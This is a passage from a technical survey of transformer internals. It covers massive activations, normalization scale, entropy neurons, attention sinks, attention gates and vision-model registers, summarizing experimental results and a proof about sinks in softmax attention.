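They also capped activations while training 2-billion-parameter models. Training failed with a cap of 100 or lower but succeeded with a cap of 1,000, though the loss jumped often and ended at 1.970, compared with 1.964 without a cap. A model with learned gates on its attention outputs trained successfully with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from attention.

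In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, DynamicTanh reached a loss of 2.216, against 1.964 for the baseline, and converged only at the lowest learning rate they tried. This conflicts with the table above. Learning rates may explain part of the difference, since the baseline here used $4.3\times10^{-3}$, about fourteen times the rate used by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Normalization may be most valuable for making fast training possible, a benefit that a comparison at a low learning rate would miss.

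Two of their modifications are relevant to whether the large values are constants. The first multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm, so that a fixed parameter can supply some of the size. In a model with gated attention, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss improved slightly. The second multiplies the output of RMSNorm by a gate computed from the token's own vector. It reduced the largest activation further, to 430, and the loss again improved slightly.

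A fixed multiplier can therefore do much of the rescaling, as one would expect if residual sinks are enabling components. But the gate depends on the input, and a gate with a separate value for each coordinate did better than one with a single value per token, so some of the rescaling may carry information. Qiu and colleagues didn't fix residual sinks at their averages in a trained model, which would have tested this directly, and they leave open why training needs the rescaling.

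### A fixed direction that keeps neurons switched off

A constant in the stream can also act as a threshold. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied this mainly in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each neuron in a feed-forward block sums its normalized input $x$ with weights $w$ and a bias $\beta_n$, and is mostly off when the sum is negative. If $b$ is the average of $x$ over a body of text, the neuron's average sum is exactly

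$$w \cdot b + \beta_n.$$

This is arithmetic and holds for any network, so the finding is the sizes of the two terms. At layer 10 of Phi-2, the median $w \cdot b$ is −1.23 and the median bias is −0.02. Phi-2's neurons are off most of the time, with the median neuron positive at 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in a copy of the model with random weights. The neurons are off almost entirely because of their response to the average vector, and the bias parameter contributes very little, although it could have had the same effect.

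Tuomi then removed the stream's component along its average direction at a single layer, at all but the first 16 positions. At layer 10, this raised the share of neuron activations above 0.5 from about 1% to nearly 10%. It also changed the model's next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.52, compared with 0.02 when the same amount was removed along a random direction. The divergence was 1.43 at layer 6 and 0.27 at layer 14. Later layers gradually rebuild the component, and removing it at every measured layer from 6 onward produced a divergence of 4.38. Doubling the component switched a few more neurons off.

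The four-coordinate example suggests that deleting a large component might switch neurons on just by shortening the vector, because normalization then magnifies what remains. To check, Tuomi kept the vector's length about the same by moving the component at layer 10 onto a different direction instead of deleting it. Moving it onto a random direction switched on nearly as many neurons as deleting it, with a KL divergence of 0.48. Moving it onto the average direction of layer 18, which is almost parallel to layer 10's, gave a KL divergence of 0.004. Magnification therefore can't be the main cause here, and the neurons depend on the component's direction.

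This looks much like $c$ in the toy example, with the sign reversed. But the removal is a zero ablation, and the replacements preserved the component's variation from token to token. Tuomi doesn't report fixing the component at its average, which would show whether a constant is enough. There is indirect evidence that a constant would be enough. Halving the component at layer 10 worsened performance by only 0.04, and at layer 8 it normally varies by about 12% around its mean. However, random noise added along this direction did 8 to 42 times as much harm as equally strong noise along a random direction, so the model is sensitive to token-to-token changes in the component.

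The component is constant only within a given kind of text. Its average direction for one set of prose has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with the average for other prose, 0.76 to 0.84 with the average for code, and almost zero with the average for a single repeated token. Repeating a single token nearly eliminates the component without any edit to the network, because it makes LayerNorm's divisor 8 to 15 times larger. The share of positions at which neurons are positive at layer 24 then rises from 9% to 79%. Only extreme repetition has this effect, since the network behaves normally even on a repeating pattern of four tokens.

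Normalization also explains much of the component's steadiness on ordinary text. When Tuomi recalculated the component with LayerNorm's divisor held at its average, the component's variance at layer 8 rose from 0.62 to 4.25.

The removal experiment gave similar results in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Qwen model's gates have no bias parameter, so all the suppression comes from the fixed direction. A wider comparison of weights and averages found the pattern in all six non-OPT models but in neither of the two models from Meta's OPT family, where LayerNorm's learned offset cancels it. In Phi-2, the average direction is mostly distinct from the massive activations, but in some models with gated feed-forward blocks, its largest coordinates are the ones with massive activations.

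### Replacing the scale with a constant

So far the scale has mattered because fixed values determine it, but the divisor differs for every token and might carry information of its own. RMSNorm gives the same result for $h$ and $2h$, so a block can't read the length of the vector directly. The length can still affect the block, because when a component writes a large value in a direction no later block reads, normalization shrinks everything else by an amount that can depend on the input.

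Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much language models need a variable scale. They replaced each LayerNorm divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, its average over tokens, and fine-tuned the models to adapt. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model irreparably, so they replaced them one at a time, with some fine-tuning after each. They also added a training penalty that pushes the vectors at different positions toward the same size. The table gives the resulting loss on OpenWebText, the kind of text they used for fine-tuning. The middle column is a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept ordinary LayerNorm.

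| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, ordinary LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, constant scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

With the constant scale, loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than the control's, which corresponds to about 1% to 7% higher perplexity. On a filtered set of other texts, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered set, GPT-2 XL had such high loss on a few unusual sequences that its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, though its median loss hardly changed.

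Two later papers got comparable results in other small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a modified GPT-2-sized model, which raised the loss by 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) phased out the variable scale while training models of up to 30 million parameters on simple stories, and the loss rose by at most 1.8%. Nobody has reported the same for a large modern model.

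Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modeling. That seems right for the task at this model size, but the original GPT-2 may still depend on its variable scale, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the new weights may perform the same function in a different way. The collapse when all the divisors change at once doesn't prove that the original model depends on the variable scale, either. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, several times the length at other positions, so one constant for all positions is badly wrong for the first. A separate constant for the first token would be a fairer test.

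The fine-tuned model adapts by no longer making the first token's vector large, and the vector's length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The share of heads with an attention sink falls much less, from 55% to 45%. Like the training experiments above, this shows that sinks can occur without large activations.

### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

The scale carries information most clearly at the last layer. There the model normalizes the stream once more, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every item in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. If every score shrinks by the same factor, their order stays the same, but the probabilities become more even and the model is less confident.

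Suppose the final vector is (3, 1, 0, 0), and the scores of two candidate words are its first two coordinates after RMSNorm. The scores are 1.90 and 0.63, which gives the first word a probability of 78%. If a neuron then writes 6 into the fourth coordinate, which no score uses, the vector becomes longer, so the scores fall to 0.88 and 0.29 and the first word's probability drops to 64%. If the neuron always wrote 6, it would be an enabling component that sets a fixed level of confidence. If it wrote 6 only when the model was likely to be wrong, it would be a carrying component, even though it would carry no information about which word comes next.

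Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that GPT-2 contains such neurons. The neurons' output weights are large but lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix multiplies by nearly zero. Katz and Belinkov had earlier speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the stream. Later researchers named them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

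To find out how entropy neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, then repeated the measurement while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Fixing a neuron at its average removes only its variation, so the entropy neurons do more than supply a constant.

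One of these neurons becomes more active when a text repeats itself, which also makes GPT-2 very sure of the next token. Limiting the neuron to its usual level during the repetition cut the output's entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2-7B.

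Baroni and colleagues fixed each of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average value, both in GPT-2 Medium and in a version of the model with a constant normalization scale. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the constant-scale version, where the neurons could not change the scale. The constant-scale version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues doubt that disabling three neurons accounts for all of this change.

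Kanavalau and colleagues identify another likely contributor. When the right word already has the highest score, multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 reduces the loss. Normalizing the final vector before computing the scores prevents the model from doing this simply by lengthening the vector. Without this normalization, the scores in their small models grew rapidly until the researchers added a penalty on the vector's size. The final normalization therefore serves a purpose that the others don't, and removing it can noticeably change the model's confidence even if the average loss rises only slightly.

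Later work on entropy neurons has had more mixed results. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave five models prompts that contradict facts learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Fixing the entropy neurons at their average values sometimes switched Phi-1.5 from its stored answer, "English", to the prompt's answer, "Japanese", but the effect was small. Among prompts on which Phi-1.5 had originally given neither answer, 2.5% switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were ablated instead. Among prompts on which it had given its stored answer, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

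Rescaling alone can't cause these switches, at least in a model with RMSNorm such as Llama-3-8B, because dividing every score by the same positive number never changes which is highest. The neurons must also directly affect the scores. In Llama-3-8B, they lack the unusually large weights that first drew attention to such neurons in GPT-2.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons, and found some that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero but that still shift the entropy of the output. The shift shrank when an intervention blocked the route through RMSNorm. Other directions that the matrix maps to nearly zero had a negligible effect, so this property alone doesn't make a component a confidence control. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a base model's entropy neurons are nearly the same after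 the training that turns it into an assistant.

Effects through the scale also distort a common estimate of how much an attention head contributes directly to a score. Researchers often calculate this estimate by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix and treating the final divisor as fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared it with the result of subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalizing again. In the original GPT-2 Small, the two differed by 49% of the average effect. With a constant scale, they are necessarily equal.

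## Attention sinks as a default target for attention

Tokens with massive activations usually also receive much more attention than their meaning explains. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. Researchers had already noticed the pattern in 2019 in BERT, an older language model, and described it as "no-op" or "null" attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and reports that sinks are consistently tokens with little content. They are markers at the edges of sentences in BERT, the first token and some punctuation in current language models, and patches of background in vision models.

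Sinks can take up most of a model's attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that 78% of heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) put an average of at least 80% of their attention on the beginning-of-text token.

### Weights that must sum to one

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The score $s_j$ that the current token gives to token $j$ is the dot product of the current token's query and $j$'s key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

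$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

A head's attention weights are always positive and sum to one. Many heads do a narrow job that only matters at a few positions. At every other position, the text contains nothing relevant to the head, but the weights still fall on some tokens, and the head adds those tokens' values.

If three irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 33%, and the head's output is an equal mixture of their content. If a sink with a score of 4 is added, it gets 54.6/57.6, or 95%, of the weight, since $e^4$ is about 54.6. Each of the other tokens then gets 1.7%. Without the sink, the head would add about 19 times as much content from the irrelevant tokens.

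The sink doesn't stop the head from attending to a token that matches the query. If one of the three tokens matches and scores 8, it gets 98% of the weight and the sink gets 2%.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token.

Zeroing massive activations damages the model partly because the sink token loses the key that attracted attention. Its attention weight then spreads over the rest of the text, and many later heads add content they would normally leave out. Setting the activations to their mean instead preserves the key.

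If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, a model without the rule shouldn't develop them. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, using small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token of a 64-token text received more than 30% of its attention on average. With softmax, 18.2% of heads had one. They then replaced $e^{s_j}$ with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1, and removed the division by the sum. Only 0.4% of heads now had a sink, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they kept the sigmoid but restored the division, 30.2% of heads had a sink.

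In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid without division reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and slightly raised the loss, from 3.07 to 3.10. Restoring the division shows that the sum-to-one rule matters more than the function applied to the scores.

### How a token becomes the sink

A sink needs a key that scores well with almost any query. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the dot product is still large. Normalization helps by making the key of a token with massive activations nearly constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. In their 7-billion-parameter training runs, increasing each head's dimension from 8 to 128 raised the share of heads with sinks from 4.1% to 46.0%.

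Attention sinks hardly depend on the meaning of the text. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama-3-8B random tokens, 91% of heads had a sink, compared with 99% on ordinary text. When they repeated a single token 64 times, the share fell to zero. All positions then have identical vectors and develop massive activations, so the first one doesn't stand out. GPT-2 XL kept most of its sinks on repeated tokens because it adds a learned vector for each position, which distinguishes the first token from the rest.

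Training can also put the sink somewhere other than the first position. When Gu and colleagues placed the same token second or third in every training text, the sink formed there. When they filled the first two positions with random tokens, it mostly formed on the second.

### A constant vector or almost nothing

What a sink delivers to the positions that attend to it is less settled. If the sink has weight $p$ and value $v_s$, the head's output is

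$$o = p\,v_s + (1-p)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values.

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that $p\,v_s$ is a constant vector that the model adds at every position. They separated the sinks' contribution from the rest of LLaMA2-7B's attention output for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", in which the sinks are "Summer" and the first period. The sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every position, and it looked very similar for other texts. In this account, the sink acts as a bias, a fixed number or vector that a layer adds to its output.

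Gu and colleagues argue that a sink contributes almost nothing because its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. In the apostrophe head, too, the beginning-of-text token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The sink would then work like an off switch, since attention on it leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

Both accounts can be true of the same head. Suppose the weights are those of the earlier example, the sink's value vector has length 0.1, and the other value vectors have length 1. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.095, while the three other tokens together contribute one of length at most 0.052, so the head's output is small and mostly constant.

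They disagree about what the model needs, and Gu and colleagues' training experiments bear on this. They gave each head an extra key, an extra value or both, as learned parameters that don't depend on the text:

| Added to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
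| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

In the last row of the table, every head has a constant vector to add to its output, but sinks still form on the first token. In the row above, every head has an added target whose value is zero, and the sinks move there without increasing the loss. So these models need somewhere to put attention weight, but they don't need a constant output. A large constant even seems to make a target less suitable as a sink, since the sinks moved back to the first token when the researchers fixed the added value at a long vector instead of zero.

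These models are small, and a large trained model may still rely on the constant that its sinks supply. One could test this by zeroing the sink's value but not its key, so that the attention weights stay the same.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. This model performed as well as standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. A version with a learned token before the text still had them. That makes sense if massive activations are how a token in the stream gets a suitable key, because a key stored as a parameter doesn't need them.

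### Keeping tokens from mixing too much

Barbero and colleagues argue that switching off many heads with attention sinks is useful because it slows the mixing of token vectors. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or nonlinear functions, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth.

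The argument rests on a bound. Let $v_i^{(0)}$ be the starting vector of token $i$ and $v_j^{(L)}$ the vector of a later token $j$ after $L$ layers. Then

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}.$$

The left side measures how much a small change to token $i$ can alter token $j$. The right side sums over all the routes the change could take, one step per layer. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight along one step, summed over heads, plus a term for a token's own residual stream. $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

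The first token can't receive information from later tokens, so attention to it doesn't carry information between them. With the numbers from the softmax example, a change that passes through two heads in a row keeps 0.03% of its size if both heads have a sink and 11% if neither does. The derivation treats attention weights as fixed, but changing the text would also change them.

To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. As the account predicts, the change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text token, and the attention patterns became smoother. But Gemma normally runs with that token, so removing it damages the model, and the damage might spread the change for reasons other than the one proposed.

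The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% in the 70-billion and 78% in the 405-billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, with the same total number of tokens. The models had similar losses, but sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and became more common with longer texts until they levelled off.

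Sun, Canziani and colleagues got results that are hard to reconcile with this. In their 7-billion-parameter models, the share of heads with sinks was 42% to 46% whether the longest training texts had 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. That could just mean that larger models level off sooner. The bigger problem is that the share fell to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1, when they computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, so that the model was never trained to predict from short contexts. With positions from 2,048 to 4,096, the share fell to 1.2%, with a perplexity of 10.6.

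A model that always works with long contexts has at least as much mixing to prevent, so it should have as many sinks as before if sinks only prevented over-mixing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help some heads ignore distant words and predict from nearby ones. Massive activations remained in these runs when the sinks disappeared. The largest reached 38,470, ten times the usual value, in the run with 13.0%.

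The over-mixing account explains why it is useful for a head to be able to avoid mixing, and a sink is one way to do this. Sigmoid attention is consistent with the account, because a head with sigmoid weights can avoid mixing by making them all small.

### Other ways to switch a head off

Some newer models have an off switch by design. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the model card for a pair of open-weight models, describes a learned number $b$ in each head that adds a term to the denominator of the softmax:

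$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

If $b$ is 4, the three irrelevant tokens in the example get 1.7% each, as before, and the remaining 95% goes to no token. This has the same effect as a sink that always scores 4 and has a value of zero. MIT HAN Lab, which did the research that named attention sinks, says OpenAI's model card credits that research for the idea.

Another solution is a gate, a set of multipliers between 0 and 1 that scale a head's output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of gate in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. Except where noted in the table, the model computes the gate from the current token's vector and applies it to the head's output.

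| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

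Gates that replace the sink can shut off each head separately at each position. In the most effective version, the average gate value is only 0.116, so the heads are mostly shut off. A gate whose value can't fall below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates computed from the current vector for each head or coordinate reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to about 5%, with a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1. Fixed gates left the share above 40%.

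The failure of fixed gates is hard to reconcile with the view that a sink only supplies a constant. The sink's key and value can be nearly the same for every text while the attention on it still changes from position to position. The next section covers what information that variation carries.

The better perplexity of the gated models doesn't show that sinks are harmful, because a gate also adds a nonlinear step to the otherwise linear calculation from the values to the head's output. Normalizing each head's output, without a gate, also reduced perplexity, to 5.847. There is some evidence that sinks hurt performance on long texts. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested smaller models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The gated and ordinary versions scored almost the same on a long-context test at that length, but after the models were extended to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated version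 scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

### Indispensable after training, unnecessary for the task

Barbero and colleagues trained some of their small models with a special token fixed at the start of every text. These models had a loss of 2.69, and 91% of their heads had a sink on the special token. Removing the token at test time eliminated the sinks and raised the loss to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed first token had a loss of 2.70, and its sinks formed on whatever word came first.

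As with massive activations, a model trained with the token needs it, but a model can learn to predict text without it. Gu and colleagues found the same with their learned keys. Removing the keys from a trained model made it much worse, but a model trained without them reached almost the same loss.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) make a similar point about the parts that build a sink in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned constant $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query. The first token's score therefore includes the term $b_Q \cdot k_1$, where $k_1$ is the first token's key, and this term is the same whichever token is attending. The term is unusually large because the first feed-forward block turns the vector that GPT-2 adds to mark the first position into a few massive activations, at coordinates where the key weights align with the query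 bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step in the smallest GPT-2 model on 300 excerpts of ordinary language, mathematics problems and code, each 40 tokens long. The table shows the attention from tokens in the second half of an excerpt to the first position, averaged over heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Zero the query bias | 25.1% |
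| Mark the first position as the second | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position vectors of positions 1 and 2 | 55.7% |
| Zero the first token's word vector | 56.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights at the three massive coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 56.3% |

Nearly all of the difference in attention comes from the signal that marks the first position, and none comes from which word is there. That signal and the query bias are the same for every text, so they can't carry information about what a text says. The experiments measure only attention, so they don't show how much each part affects GPT-2's predictions.

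Each of these parts is missing from some other model that has sinks. Many architectures have no query bias. Gu and colleagues trained a model without a position signal, and 20.4% of its heads had a sink, slightly more than in their standard model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with attention, the share of heads with a sink in their model rose to 73.9%.

Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that sinks meet a computational need, and that training meets this need with whatever components are available. They warn that if one mechanism is removed before training, the model may just develop another. The model seems to need a way to turn attention off, since models with sigmoid attention or suitable gates do without sinks. With ordinary softmax attention, sinks may be strictly necessary. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a separate 2026 proof by Ran-Milo that certain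 attention computations can't be done without one.

### Register tokens in vision models

Vision transformers split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some also have massive activations, on patches that vary from image to image. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that zeroing the two largest in OpenAI's image model CLIP ViT-L substantially lowered classification accuracy, while setting them to their means made a negligible difference.

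In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the image patches. Models trained with registers had smoother attention maps and performed better on later tasks. Darcet and colleagues suggested that registers collect information about the whole image, which would make them components that carry information.

Sun, Chen and colleagues offered a different explanation. In the largest of Meta's DINOv2 models with registers, only the third of the four registers had massive activations. In the last layer, that register also received most of the attention from the token that summarizes the image, so it looks like a sink. They then replaced every register's output, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. A register fixed this way can't collect information about the image being processed. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard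 test of image classification.

| Model | Registers unchanged | Registers fixed at their means |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| ViT-G | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The registers carry no information that matters for classifying these images. The average also came from ImageNet, so the result covers only one kind of picture and one task. Finding an object's outline, for instance, may depend on registers in ways that naming the object doesn't.

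The results are also consistent with a weaker version of Darcet and colleagues' suggestion. Registers may well collect information about the whole image that the classifier never uses, or that the summary token also collects independently.

Su and colleagues observed that sinks in vision models fall on background patches, but this doesn't show whether the sinks hold a constant or a summary of the image. A model could store either one in a patch of empty sky while losing equally little information. Fixing the registers at their means on tasks other than classification would be a better test.

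## When the amount of attention on a sink carries information

In the earlier softmax example, a sink with a score of 4 gets 95% of the weight when none of the three other tokens matches the query. If one of them matches with a score of 7, that token gets 95% and the sink falls to 5%. The sink's key, score and value are unchanged, but the head has switched from idle to active.

### Fixing the vector, the weight or the whole output

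Suppose again that the sink's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1. Suppose also that half of the inputs contain a match. The table shows what the head adds to the stream normally, and what it adds if an experimenter holds the sink's weight at its average of 50% and divides the remaining weight among the other tokens in their usual proportions.

| Input | Weight on the sink | Sink's contribution | Other tokens' contribution |
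|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 95% | 0.095 | at most 0.05 |
| Match | 5% | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| No match, weight fixed | 50% | 0.05 | at most 0.50 |
| Match, weight fixed | 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the weight fixed, the head contributes up to ten times as much irrelevant content when it should be idle, and about half as much relevant content when it should be active. Fixing the value vector at its average changes nothing, because the vector was already constant. The weight is therefore a carrying component, while the sink's key is an enabling one, much like $c$ in the toy example. The key sets a threshold of about 4, the score a matching token needs to take half of the weight.

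Fixing the head's whole output at its average is a less specific test because it removes both the switching and whatever the matching token contributes. A drop in performance therefore shows that the head carries information, but not which of the two the model depends on.

Sun, Chen and colleagues held the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B constant. This nearly fixed the sinks' keys and values, but the queries and keys of all the other tokens could still vary. Their result is therefore compatible with a model that relies heavily on how much attention the sinks get.

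### Heads that are idle on some inputs

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds little. They trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on artificial text. Each character usually depended only on the one before it, with fixed probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), however, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger, so "it" was always followed by "i". The trained head attended to the preceding character at the three triggers and to the beginning-of-text token, which had the shortest value vector, everywhere else.

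In both this small model and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, nearly every other token gave the sink the same score. The sink then loses weight because another token outscores it, as in the example, not because its own score drops.

Guo and colleagues also found a head in Llama 2-7B, head 25 of layer 16, whose attention pattern depends on the kind of text. On code from GitHub it attends to many different tokens, while on Wikipedia articles it attends almost entirely to the first one. A constant could probably replace this head's output without much loss if the reference distribution contained only Wikipedia articles, but probably not if it also included code.

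The amount of attention on sinks may also carry information about a whole answer. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that uses it to predict whether a model is making things up. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors, which add something to the residual stream when a head attends to them. This shows only that a classifier can read the signal, and the model itself may not use it.

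*One Token Is Enough* (2026) added a sink token to diffusion language models, which write a text by filling in its words over several passes. The token still improved a small model trained with the token's value vector fixed at zero in every layer, so a model trained this way needs only the attention weight on the sink. This agrees with the earlier finding of Gu and colleagues that sinks readily form on a learned key with a zero value.

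A trained model may also use the sink's value vector. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sinks' value vectors tend to point in the opposite direction to those of meaningful tokens. From an experiment that scaled the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper concludes that the sink normally cancels some of the content that leaks in from weakly attended tokens. A constant vector could also do this, so replacing the value vector with its average would show whether any variation in it matters.

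### A proof for behavior that depends on a trigger

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention can't do a certain on/off job without a sink. In the task, every sequence starts with the same beginning-of-text token and has one trigger token at a random later position. Three coordinates of a token's vector mark it as the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in the first token, where they are zero. At the trigger's position $j$, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out the first:

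$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}.$$

At every other position it has to output zero.

The main theorem covers a single attention layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's largest error over all inputs and positions is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the attention weight on the first token is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every position except the trigger's.

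The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head regularly leaves a fixed share of its attention, say 10%, on ordinary tokens when it should output zero. The value matrix must then shrink those tokens' vectors to almost nothing. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it has to output information about what the tokens contain.

If two sequences of three tokens differ only in one content coordinate of the middle token, the correct answers at the trigger differ by half of that difference. The model has shrunk both middle tokens to nearly zero, so its two answers can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value vector they include. For a suitable choice of coordinate, varying that amount can't produce both correct answers.

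For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer puts nearly all of its attention on the first token, at one or more ordinary positions, for most sequences whose trigger comes third or later. Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers and four heads per layer on the task, and one head put almost no attention on the first token while others had strong sinks.

The result depends on the attention weights summing to one. If the weights are instead $\max(0, \text{score})$ divided by the number of tokens, a single layer can solve the task exactly with no attention on the first token. The proof extends to other kinds of attention only if their weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, so it does not cover designs such as OpenAI's learned term in the denominator, which lets the weights sum to nearly zero.

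The theorem also assumes a model simpler than a real transformer. It has no feed-forward blocks or residual connections, and its output must be very close to zero whenever the trigger is absent. A real model can tolerate a little leaked content, or cancel it in a later block. In the theorem's setup, the first token is also the only one without random content, so the sink can't form anywhere else. In ordinary text it might form on another predictable token, and Ran-Milo warns that penalizing attention to the first token may just move the sink.

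In this task, the first token's vector is the same in every sequence, so it carries no information about any particular one. The attention weight on this token stays near one at every position except the trigger's, where the head needs to attend to other tokens. A model that solves the task therefore needs both a constant vector and a varying weight.

### Later sinks as tags

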